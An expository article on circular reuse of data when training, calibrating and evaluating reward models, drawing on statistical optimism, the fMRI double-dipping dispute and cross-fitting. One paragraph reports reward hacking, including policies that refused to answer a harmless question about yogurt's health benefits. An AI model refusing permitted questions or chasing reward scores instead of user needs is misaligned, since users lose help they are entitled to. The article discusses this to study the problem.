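# When one dataset both trains and corrects a reward model

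## Reward models, corrections and the ways data gets reused

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of chatbots and other large language models train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgment, which is slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, prices one human comparison at two to five dollars and recommends three annotators for each pair of responses.

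A newly trained reward model usually needs correction because some of its training labels are wrong, and its scores may be overconfident or favour long answers regardless of content. A correction is any step that alters a reward model, its scores or its training labels to remove an error: calibration (adjusting scores to match observed frequencies or trusted labels), debiasing, relabelling or filtering. Because good preference data is expensive, developers often correct a model with the same data they used to train it, or with data they will later use to evaluate it. The corrected model can then look better than it is. Neuroscientists call this fault double dipping, or circularity. Little work on reward modelling discusses it under either name, so most of the theory comes from statistics.

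### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. The model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

To connect scores with preferences, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

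$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

Training lowers the average log loss, which for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss for a pair is 0.05 if the model gave the chosen response a 95% chance, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 3.0 if it gave it 5%, so confident mistakes add the most to the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. It concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs kept out of every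 earlier step), its calibration and its downstream effects, since the raw score has no absolute meaning.

Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen. Best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models also filter training data and grade other models. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere uses a single reward model for online preference learning,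 evaluation and data filtering, and that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled about four million of the samples in that model's first training stage.

Preference labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among the labellers OpenAI used. A large model can memorise an annotator's choice even when another annotator might well have chosen the other response. Cohere's team saw performance collapse when the model trained on the same data a second time. Lambert says a single pass is the most common practice for this reason, although *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several recent projects with strong results from two or more. Memorisation should therefore be measured for each reward model.

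### Four jobs for one dataset

A set of preference pairs can be used to train the reward model, correct it, select among versions or settings by their measured performance, or evaluate the final result. Reuse is circular when the same data is used to make a choice or fit a correction and then to judge the result, and the statistic used to judge it is not independent of that choice or fit. Using the same pairs for any two of these four purposes can be circular, though some combinations are far more harmful than others. The combinations in the table are derived from this definition, not taken from a published scheme.

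| Same data used to | How it becomes circular | When the harm is small |
|---|---|---|
| Train and correct | The scores have absorbed the labels' noise, so the model seems to need less correction than it does | The model has memorised little |
| Train and select | The version that memorised most wins | All versions memorise equally |
| Train and evaluate | Memorised labels count as correct predictions | Many pairs per fitted parameter |
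| Correct and select | The most flexible correction fits the noise best and wins | All candidates have equally simple corrections |
| Correct and evaluate | Fitting the noise counts as improvement | One or two parameters, many pairs |
| Select and evaluate | The winner's score includes its luck | Few candidates, far apart |

The condition about independence matters because reuse alone does no harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends centring rewards around zero by subtracting their running mean. A developer can safely compute that mean on the training pairs, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the gaps between scores or the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which depend only on those gaps.

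### Apparent quality, true quality and optimism

The apparent quality of a reward model is its measured performance on data that influenced its training, correction or selection. Its true quality is its expected performance on new data from the population of interest. Optimism is apparent quality minus true quality. The vocabulary goes back to the statistician Bradley Efron, who worked with errors instead of quality in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986) and so defined optimism as true error minus apparent error. The gap arises, in Efron's words, because "the data have been used twice".

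Efron's opening example is a football player's 100 field-goal attempts. A logistic regression with two parameters, predicting success from distance, got 31 of the 100 wrong, and Efron estimated that this understated the true error by only 1.2 percentage points. The same regression, fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, got 40% of them wrong, which understated the true error by an estimated 6.6 points.

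For squared error there is an exact formula. Call the labels $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and the fitted model's predictions for the same data points $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_n$. Then, as Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write it,

$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, \hat z_i).$$

The proof subtracts the squared error of the prediction $\hat z_i$ against the old label $z_i$ from its squared error against a fresh label $z_i'$ drawn for the same input. The squared terms have the same expectation in both errors and cancel, which leaves $2E[z_i \hat z_i] - 2E[z_i' \hat z_i]$. The fresh label is independent of the prediction, so the second term equals $2E[z_i]E[\hat z_i]$, and the difference is twice the covariance of $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$.

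The covariance measures how strongly the model's prediction for a data point would have followed that point's label if chance had made the label come out differently. Optimism is twice the average covariance over all the points. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, describe the covariance as the "self-influence" of each label and note that the theorem needs no assumption about how the model was fitted. A prediction that ignores its label has no optimism, while a model that reproduces every label has covariance $\sigma^2$ at each point, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. That model's apparent error is zero, and its expected error against fresh labels at the same inputs is $2\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ from the noise it memorised and $\sigma^2$ from the noise in the fresh labels.

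The formula carries over to reward models quite directly. When predictions are 0 or 1, squared error is the share of wrong answers, so the formula covers pairwise accuracy. If the labels are coin flips, with variance 1/4, a model that memorises them is right on 100% of the old labels and 50% of new ones, a gap of 50 points, which is 2 × 1/4. For log loss, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) gives a version that uses the covariance between the label and the log-odds of the predicted probability. Under Bradley–Terry those log-odds are the score gap, so a reward model's expected optimism in log loss is the average covariance between each label and the model's score gap for that pair.

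The formula is limited because it assumes new labels for the same inputs, whereas a reward model in use scores new prompts and responses. Rosset and Tibshirani add two terms to account for this, an excess bias and an excess variance. Neither is negative for least-squares regression, though the variance term can be for some other methods. Patil and colleagues stress that models which fit every training label can still predict well on new inputs. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is good or bad.

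Searching for the best-fitting model makes its training error more optimistic. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two ways of building a regression from a few of many candidate variables: best-subset selection, which searches for the combination that fits best, and the lasso, which shrinks coefficients until some reach zero. When both methods select the same number of variables on average, the training error from best-subset selection is generally far more optimistic, so counting the final model's parameters doesn't account for the effect of the search.

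### A worked example: fitting a temperature

Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of its training pairs and 70% of new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts 68–75% on validation data as good, and a gap this large is realistic. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Evans and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on scientists' rankings of five research ideas. When they included the pairs implied by the others, training accuracy was about 90% and test accuracy was below 60%, so they kept only the four pairs of adjacent ideas in each ranking.

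The developer now fits a temperature to make the model's confidence match how often it is right. The temperature is a single positive number $T$ that divides every score, so the predicted probability becomes $\sigma(\text{gap}/T)$. A larger $T$ makes the model less confident. No value of $T$ changes which response scores higher, so accuracy on new pairs stays at 70%.

Suppose every pair has a score gap of 2.94, which means 95% confidence at $T = 1$. The log loss is then lowest when confidence equals the share of pairs the model gets right. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) chooses $T$ by setting these two equal on a validation set. The model gets 95% of the training pairs right, so the best temperature on those pairs is 1 and the correction does nothing. It gets only 70% of the held-out pairs right, so the best temperature there is about 3.5, which lowers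 confidence to 70%.

On the training pairs, the temperature fitted to those pairs has a log loss of 0.20, against 0.40 for the one fitted to held-out pairs, so someone who compared them there would choose the wrong one. On new pairs, the losses are 0.93 and 0.61 respectively. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.69, so the model calibrated on its training pairs is worse than no model on this measure. The choice of temperature would not affect best-of-N sampling, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A filter that keeps only pairs with confidence above 90% would keep all of them under the training-pair temperature and none under the held-out one. In reinforcement learning, scores 3.5 times too large have the same effect as a penalty 3.5 times too weak.

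A temperature is a single parameter, so it can hardly fit noise. Fitting it on training pairs causes trouble because the reward model's scores have already moved towards those pairs' labels. Evaluating the temperature on the same held-out pairs used to fit it is a much smaller problem. By the approximation in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, the covariances in a model of this kind sum to roughly the number of fitted parameters, so the optimism in log loss is about $1/n$, or 0.001 with 1,000 pairs. With training pairs it was above 0.7. More flexible corrections need more care. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that matrix scaling, which fits $C^2 + C$ parameters for $C$ classes, typically overfits unless the validation set is large. It is cleanest to keep the calibration data separate from both the training set and the test set, as in *When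 Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026).

### Overfitting, distribution shift and reward hacking

Overfitting means that a model has learned the noise in its training labels and predicts worse as a result, while circularity is a fault in how someone measures or corrects the model. The two often occur together, as in the temperature example, but either can occur without the other. An overfitted model tested on held-out pairs gets a poor but accurate score. Circularity without overfitting can arise when ten reward models, each right 70% of the time and none overfitted, are tested on the same 500 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average, and reporting that figure as its accuracy is circular because the same pairs were used to select and score it.

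Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is fitted on and the data it is used on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, and these may be very different from the benchmark data. This problem affects an independent test set as much as a reused one.

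Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, begins when the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes it from overfitting because the policy does improve on the reward model's scores, but those scores are the wrong measure of what users want. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a held-out reward model penalised them. New preference pairs from the same source as the old ones would remove the circularity but might not stop the refusals, if annotators in that source also preferred them.

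The check on a correction is circular if noise in the labels or scores that shaped the correction could also enter the number used to judge it. This can happen when the temperature is fitted and checked on training pairs. Fitting it on some held-out pairs and checking it on others avoids the problem, as does cross-fitting, in which every pair gets its score from a model trained without it. Noise can carry over even when no pair is duplicated. In rankings like those of Bao and colleagues, a scientist who places idea A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. A random split of all the pairs could put the first two in training and the third in the test set, so a mistake in that scientist's ranking could affect both. Splitting by scientist prevents this by keeping all of a scientist's pairs in the same set.

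## The dispute over double dipping in brain imaging

In 2009 two groups of researchers reported that many published brain-imaging studies had used the same scans twice, first to choose which parts of the brain to examine and then to measure the response there. Other neuroscientists and statisticians disputed how much harm this had done. The dispute led to a rule for telling harmful reuse from harmless reuse. It also led to a simple check, running the whole analysis on random numbers, that other fields can use.

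Most of these studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers often pick the voxels that respond most strongly to whatever they are studying, call these a region of interest, and report the average response in that region. Each measured response is a true response plus noise, and voxels whose noise happens to be favourable are more likely to be picked. If the researchers compute the average from the same scans they used to pick the voxels, it includes that favourable noise. New scans of the same voxels would have new noise, so the average would usually be lower.

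### Finding effects in random numbers

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) began with a real experiment in which volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know if activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, revealed what kind of object a person was looking at and which judgment they were making. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels, keeping every voxel in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001, a difference that noise alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries in a given comparison. Then they split the data in what looks like the proper way, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified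 both the kind of object and the task more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equally good results. The selection step had used the even runs before the data were split, so it favoured voxels whose noise happened to line up with the conditions in the same way in both halves. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original figures had not shown which of the two findings would hold up.

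Random numbers are an extreme case, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels with a real effect in it. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to conditions C and D. They correctly located the block by searching for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels searched. They then used the same data to compare A with B inside the region, where the true difference was zero. At the 5% significance level, about five in 100 simulated experiments should have shown a difference, but 20 did, and nine of those passed the 1% level. The excess came from voxels at the edge of the region, some of which had been included because noise had raised their response to A, while noise in the response to B had no effect on which voxels were selected.

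Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science* and three leading neuroscience journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the papers, or 42%, and could not tell from the description in another 20. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and they could not tell how large each distortion was.

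### When selection does no harm

Kriegeskorte and colleagues defined the independence condition precisely for selection. The result must be statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which assumes that the effect being tested is absent. A region defined purely by anatomy meets this condition because noise in the scans did not influence its borders.

Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose that researchers select voxels with a high total response to A and B, then test whether A and B differ. This seems safe, since a high total doesn't favour either condition. Let $a$ and $b$ be the noise in a voxel's average response to each condition, from $n_A$ and $n_B$ separate trials with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the total and the difference is

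$$\mathrm{Cov}(a+b,\; a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_A} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n_B}.$$

The covariance of $a + b$ with $a - b$ is zero only if the two conditions have the same number of trials. With 40 trials of A and 10 of B, the average for B is much noisier, so voxels with a high total tend to be ones where noise raised B's average, and B will seem to produce the stronger response. Weighting each condition by its number of trials fixes this, because the covariance of $n_A a + n_B b$ with $a - b$ is $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2$, which is zero however unequal the numbers are. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, study a selection method of this type, which they call the flattened average, for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. In fMRI, some bias can remain even with balanced trials, because the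 noise at one moment resembles the noise a moment later.

A criterion can also break the rule when researchers aren't searching for a strong effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (2019) describes a hypothetical study of neurons before and after a manipulation. The researchers find no overall change, so they split the neurons by their initial activity and find that those with low activity have become more active. Some of those neurons' first readings were low by chance, and their second readings would have been higher even if the researchers had done nothing.

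Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend avoiding selection where possible, by testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who need to select should use all the data for both selection and measurement only if they can show that the two steps are independent. Otherwise they should select on some scanning runs and measure on others, or rotate the split so that every run is used for testing. If they rotate, they have to repeat the selection within each split, because choosing a region once from all the data would make the analysis circular again. If they can't split the data, they can try to simulate how much the selection distorts the result. As a last resort, they can publish the result and mark it as circular in the figure itself.

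### Correlations that looked too high

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) took up the problem because they found some reported correlations hard to believe. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain area and distress at being left out of a game. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

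Their doubt rested on an old result about measurement. Noise in two measures weakens the correlation between them, by an amount that depends on each measure's reliability, which is roughly how well it agrees with itself when researchers repeat it on the same people:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

Vul and colleagues estimated from earlier research that the reliability of personality and emotion scales is at most about 0.8 and that of fMRI is about 0.7. With those reliabilities, the expected correlation between a trait and a brain area's activity would be at most $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, or just under 0.75 (they give it as 0.74), even if the activity tracked the trait perfectly. Many of the 274 significant correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher than that.

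The articles' methods sections were often too brief to explain how the correlations had been calculated, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the research teams. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had calculated a separate correlation with the trait for each voxel, picked voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and no real relationship, and it produced very high correlations and tidy scatter plots. They also chose a set of stocks, out of 3,315, for their correlation with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska, and the set had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature readings over ten trading days.

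This kind of selection can distort a study's pattern of results as well as its numbers. In a study of jealousy, researchers picked one brain area because its activity correlated with self-rated jealousy in men, and a second because its activity correlated with self-rated jealousy in women. The first area had a correlation of 0.88 in men and almost none in women, while the second showed the reverse. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same contrast, so it is not strong evidence that jealousy works differently in men and women.

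They suggested two remedies. Researchers can define the region before they look at the behavioural scores, or they can pick voxels using half of each person's scanning runs and calculate the correlation from the other half. The drawback of splitting the runs is smaller than it might seem, because everyone stays in the study. Each person's brain measurement becomes noisier by a factor of about 1.4, but the researchers no longer need a harsh correction for testing thousands of voxels.

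### False effects or exaggerated ones?

The replies to Vul and colleagues are easier to follow if we separate whether the reported correlations exist from whether they are as large as reported.

The critics of Vul et al. had the better case on whether the reported correlations exist. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that testing every voxel in the brain for a correlation is a single valid step, and that the number reported afterwards describes the result rather than testing it again. They added that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in studies of typical size. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, argued similarly that a threshold correctly adjusted for multiple testing leaves at most a 5% chance that any voxel in the brain passes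 by luck. If a study used such a threshold, a simulation of pure noise has little bearing on its findings.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted this. They did not object to a properly corrected search of the whole brain, and they conceded that their noise simulations might have given the wrong impression. But they maintained that some studies had corrected badly. Several had treated any cluster of ten neighbouring voxels, each passing p < 0.005, as safe from false alarms. When Vul and colleagues tested this threshold with one study's scanner settings, pure noise produced such a cluster in nearly every run. Most of the articles they had surveyed did not make this error.

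All sides agreed that the reported correlations were too high on average, but disagreed about how much this mattered. Lieberman and colleagues compared the circular correlations in Vul's survey with the independent ones and put the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest. This comparison probably understates the bias, because the independent correlations had also been selected for statistical significance. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) works through an example with a true correlation of 0.4, 20 people, and ten regions fixed in advance. After a correction for ten tests, a correlation has to reach 0.6 to count as significant, and the significant ones average 0.69. A journal that printed only those would exaggerate the effect by more than two-thirds, even though no one had used the scans to choose a region.

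Yarkoni concluded that small samples and strict thresholds, more than circular analysis, caused the high correlations. The two explanations overlap. In the example, the researchers choose the regions independently but decide which correlations to report by looking at those same correlations, so noise still influences both which correlations they report and how large those correlations are. Vul and colleagues made much the same connection in their reply, describing circular analysis as a version of the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish their significant results and leave the others unpublished. In circular analysis, the unreported results come from thousands of voxels in a single study.

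The most direct evidence of the bias's size was a reanalysis by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a circular correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56 when the measurement came from separate scanning runs. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 66% to 31%. Vul and colleagues knew of no other such reanalysis, so this one can't settle how large the bias was elsewhere. They did report that 66 of the 78 correlations above their ceiling of 0.74 came from circular analyses.

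Nichols and Poline objected that the ceiling applies to the correlation in the whole population, and that a small sample can exceed it by chance. Their example, that a correlation of 0.9 among 25 people is consistent with a true value of 0.7, overstates this, because the standard calculation (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.96, which excludes 0.7. But with 12 people, the average size of the studies in Vul's survey that had found correlations of 0.8, the interval is about 0.67 to 0.97, which includes 0.7. A very high correlation in one small study is therefore weak evidence of circularity, while a large collection of them, mostly from circular analyses, is much stronger evidence.

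Lieberman and colleagues also argued in their defence that nobody meant these correlations as estimates of strength. Vul and colleagues answered with published counterexamples. One was a 2005 paper, co-written by Lieberman, that compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much of the variation.

### What the 2010 exchange settled

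A year later, five participants from different sides answered the same 14 questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They agreed that slight distortions were common in neuroscience and severe errors less so, that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, and that conclusions drawn from circular tests are never acceptable. None of them wanted to discourage researchers from exploring their data.

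They remained divided over whether a paper should print a circular estimate. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no. Nichols would allow it if it was clearly labeled and a valid test had detected the effect, and Lindquist took a similar view. Poldrack generally wanted a non-circular estimate printed beside it. Part of the disagreement was about time and money. Nichols thought properly estimating an effect's size required a second group of people, and wrote that "life is too short and research budgets too limited" to run every experiment twice.

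They also had to work out what makes two datasets independent. Separate scanning runs from one person have separate measurement noise, but they share whatever is unusual about that person. The group agreed that new runs are enough to draw conclusions about the people in the study, but that conclusions about people in general require new people. By that standard, even Poldrack and Mumford's 0.56 may overestimate the population value, since it came from other runs of the same people.

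### Does reusing data raise error rates?

Most methodologists assume that double dipping inflates the rate of false positives. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022), an audit of one field's archive, states that it does so when uncorrected, and cites a study in which researchers chose their time windows after looking at the differences between conditions. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disagrees, arguing that an error rate belongs to the specific conclusion a researcher reports and depends only on the number of tests behind that conclusion. For example, someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows an eight can truthfully report that the last roll had a 5% chance of showing an eight, although the chance of at least one eight in 20 rolls is 64%. In Rubin's view, circularity arises when a researcher uses one result both to suggest a hypothesis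 and to support it, which is a mistake in theoretical reasoning and doesn't change the statistical error rate.

Kriegeskorte's simulated brain is a good test of this argument. Each simulated experiment contained one comparison of A with B, planned in advance. Rubin's formula for the error rate is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $k$ the number of tests behind the conclusion. For one test at the 5% level, the formula gives 5%, but the error rate in the simulation was 20%. Rubin could answer that the rate refers to an imaginary series of new samples from the region the researcher finally selected. For new scans of a fixed region, 5% would be correct, but the researcher has only the scans already used to help define the region's border.

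Rubin writes that testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is acceptable "as long as the second test's result is independent from the first test's result". This condition is very close to Kriegeskorte's rule, and the comparison of A with B fails it. Rubin is right that reuse alone does no harm, but the broader claim that double dipping doesn't raise error rates holds only where the two results are independent. The argument also doesn't address effect size. A correlation that falls from 0.81 to 0.56 on separate data was too high, however the error is classified.

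### From voxels to reward models

None of these papers deals with reward models, so the comparison here is an inference. Selection on noise works the same way in both fields, whether a developer is choosing among versions of a reward model, subsets of preference pairs or corrections. As in the example of the neurons, if a developer picks the ten topics on which a reward model scored worst, applies a useless correction and tests those topics on new pairs, accuracy will probably go up. A developer can also adapt the check with random numbers by shuffling the preference labels and seeing whether the procedure still shows an improvement. New labels from the same annotators don't establish how the model would do with different annotators, just as new scans of the same people provide little evidence about other people.

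Brain imaging studies have far fewer subjects than reward model tests have preference pairs. With 10 people and 10,000 unrelated voxels of pure noise, the highest correlation would typically be above 0.9. By contrast, if 10,000 reward models were each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, the best would score only about 74% on 2,000 preference pairs. Developers usually compare far fewer versions than that, and the versions tend to make the same mistakes, so chance raises the best score even less.

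Reward models also absorb noise by memorising training labels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat a classifier's weights as a gradual form of selection, since they make some voxels count more than others instead of keeping or dropping them. They note that with 100 voxels and 100 data points, a linear classifier can always separate two groups perfectly, even if the groups don't differ. The risk is greater for a large reward model, which has far more adjustable weights than training pairs. Everyone in brain imaging recognised that testing a classifier on its own training data was a mistake, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no paper that had done it. The errors they found came from choosing the voxels, an earlier step that few researchers thought of as fitting. Corrections may be the equivalent step in reward modelling. A developer who would never report training accuracy might still use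 training scores to fit a temperature or decide which labels to remove.

The best defence of the brain-imaging studies is that a corrected search shows where an effect is, and its size can be measured later. This defence is of little help to developers of reward models, who seldom doubt that a model does better than chance. They want to know whether a correction raised its accuracy from 72% to 74%, and a bias of two points is enough to give the wrong answer.

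## Cross-fitting in statistics, and when it can be skipped

Brain-imaging researchers who choose voxels on some scanning runs and measure the response on others use only part of their data for each step. Statisticians who use machine learning as one step in a longer calculation have the same problem, and their standard solution is cross-fitting. They split the data into folds, fit a model on all but one, apply it to the fold left out, and repeat until every data point has a score from a model that was not fitted to it. Every point is therefore used in both steps.

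Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) gave cross-fitting its best-known theory in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. They distinguish two sources of error, an imperfect first model and the use of the same data twice, and each needs its own remedy. Later work has found cases in which researchers can safely use the data twice. Those cases matter for reward models because cross-fitting requires training a separate reward model for each fold.

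### A model inside an estimate

Suppose an economist wants to know whether raising the pay for a small online job gets it filled sooner. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, take this example from research on MTurk, a platform for such jobs. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of the time until someone takes the job, $D$ the logarithm of the pay, and $X$ everything else about the job, including the text of its description. The partially linear model is

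$$Y = \theta_0 D + g_0(X) + U, \qquad D = m_0(X) + V,$$

where the noise $V$ averages zero for any given $X$, and $U$ averages zero for any given $X$ and $D$. The economist wants $\theta_0$, a single number. The functions $g_0$ and $m_0$ describe how a job's features affect its waiting time and its pay. They are of no interest in themselves, but tedious jobs may both pay more and wait longer, so ignoring them would distort $\theta_0$.

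The obvious method is to train a flexible model $\hat g$ to predict the part of $Y$ that depends on $X$, subtract it, and regress what remains on $D$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i D_i\,(Y_i - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

Correcting a reward model has a similar structure, though Chernozhukov and colleagues don't discuss it. The reward model is the large, flexible first stage, and the correction, such as a temperature, is a small second stage that takes the reward model's output as given.

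### Errors from an imperfect first stage

Substituting the model for $Y$ into the formula gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{\sum_i D_i U_i}{\sum_i D_i^2} + \frac{\sum_i D_i\,(g_0(X_i) - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

The term with $U_i$ is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other term is the first stage's error multiplied by $D$, which doesn't average to zero. Flexible models need regularisation, smoothing or shrinkage that stops them from fitting noise, and this leaves systematic errors that shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Statisticians call the result regularisation bias. It arises even if the economist trains $\hat g$ on separate data, so it isn't a form of circularity.

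The remedy is to train a second model, $\hat m$, to predict pay from the job's features, and to use only the part of pay that it can't predict, $\hat V = D - \hat m(X)$:

$$\check\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,(Y_i - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i \hat V_i D_i}.$$

The systematic errors of the two models now enter as a product, $(\hat m - m_0)(\hat g - g_0)$. With 10,000 jobs and noise of variance 1, the estimate's standard error is about 0.01. If each model is typically off by 0.05, the obvious method can be off by about 0.05, or five standard errors, while the product is only 0.0025.

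The estimate $\check\theta$ is the value of $\theta$ at which the average of a certain expression, called a score, equals zero:

$$\psi = (Y - \theta D - g(X))\,(D - m(X)).$$

("Score" here does not mean a reward model's output.) Changing $g$ slightly from its true value, by $\Delta g(X)$, changes the expected score by $-E[\Delta g(X)\,V]$, which is zero because $V$ averages zero at every $X$. Changing $m$ by $\Delta m(X)$ changes it by $-E[\Delta m(X)\,U]$, which is zero because $U$ also averages zero at every $X$. A score whose expected value is unchanged by small first-stage errors is called orthogonal, or Neyman orthogonal after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The obvious method's score is not orthogonal, because the same change in $g$ shifts its expected value by $-E[\Delta g(X)\,D]$, which need not be zero.

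### Own-observation bias

Orthogonality is enough only if the first stage's errors are unrelated to the noise in the data used for the second stage. One term left in the error of $\check\theta$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i\,(\hat g(X_i) - g_0(X_i)).$$

If the economist trained $\hat g$ on other jobs, $V_i$ is independent of $\hat g$ and the products average out to zero. If job $i$ was in the training data, training has pulled $\hat g(X_i)$ towards $Y_i$, which depends on $V_i$ because pay affects waiting time. The products then tend to have the same sign and don't cancel. This is own-observation bias, which Chernozhukov and colleagues call bias from overfitting. The covariance that produces Efron's optimism also appears here, but it distorts a later estimate that uses $\hat g$ instead of a reported error rate.

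To show how little reuse it takes, Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an artificial first stage that is almost perfect. At each of the $N$ points used to fit it, it predicts

$$\hat g(X_i) = g_0(X_i) + \delta\,(Y_i - g_0(X_i)), \qquad \delta = N^{-1/2+\epsilon},$$

for some small positive $\epsilon$. Each prediction is the correct value plus a small fraction $\delta$ of whatever is left of that point's own outcome. Putting this into the formula for $\check\theta$, with the true $m_0$, gives an exact result:

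$$\check\theta = (1-\delta)\,(\theta_0 + \text{sampling error}).$$

For example, suppose that $\theta_0 = 1$, the noise has variance 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$. With 10,000 observations, $\delta$ is 0.025, so the estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too low and a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 29% of the time. With a million observations, the first stage is more accurate and $\delta$ falls to 0.004, but the standard error falls faster, to 0.001. The estimate is then four standard errors too low, and the interval contains the true value only about 2% of the time.

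In Chernozhukov and colleagues' simulation of this example, the estimates were clearly below the true value when the same data served both stages. Two-fold cross-fitting with the same contrived fit removed the bias completely and left the spread of the estimates roughly unchanged. The formula also shows that reuse would cause no bias if $\theta_0$ were zero, because the leaked part of each outcome would then be only $U_i$, which is unrelated to $V_i$. As in Kriegeskorte's rule for brain imaging, the harm from reuse depends on whether the reused noise is related to the quantity being measured.

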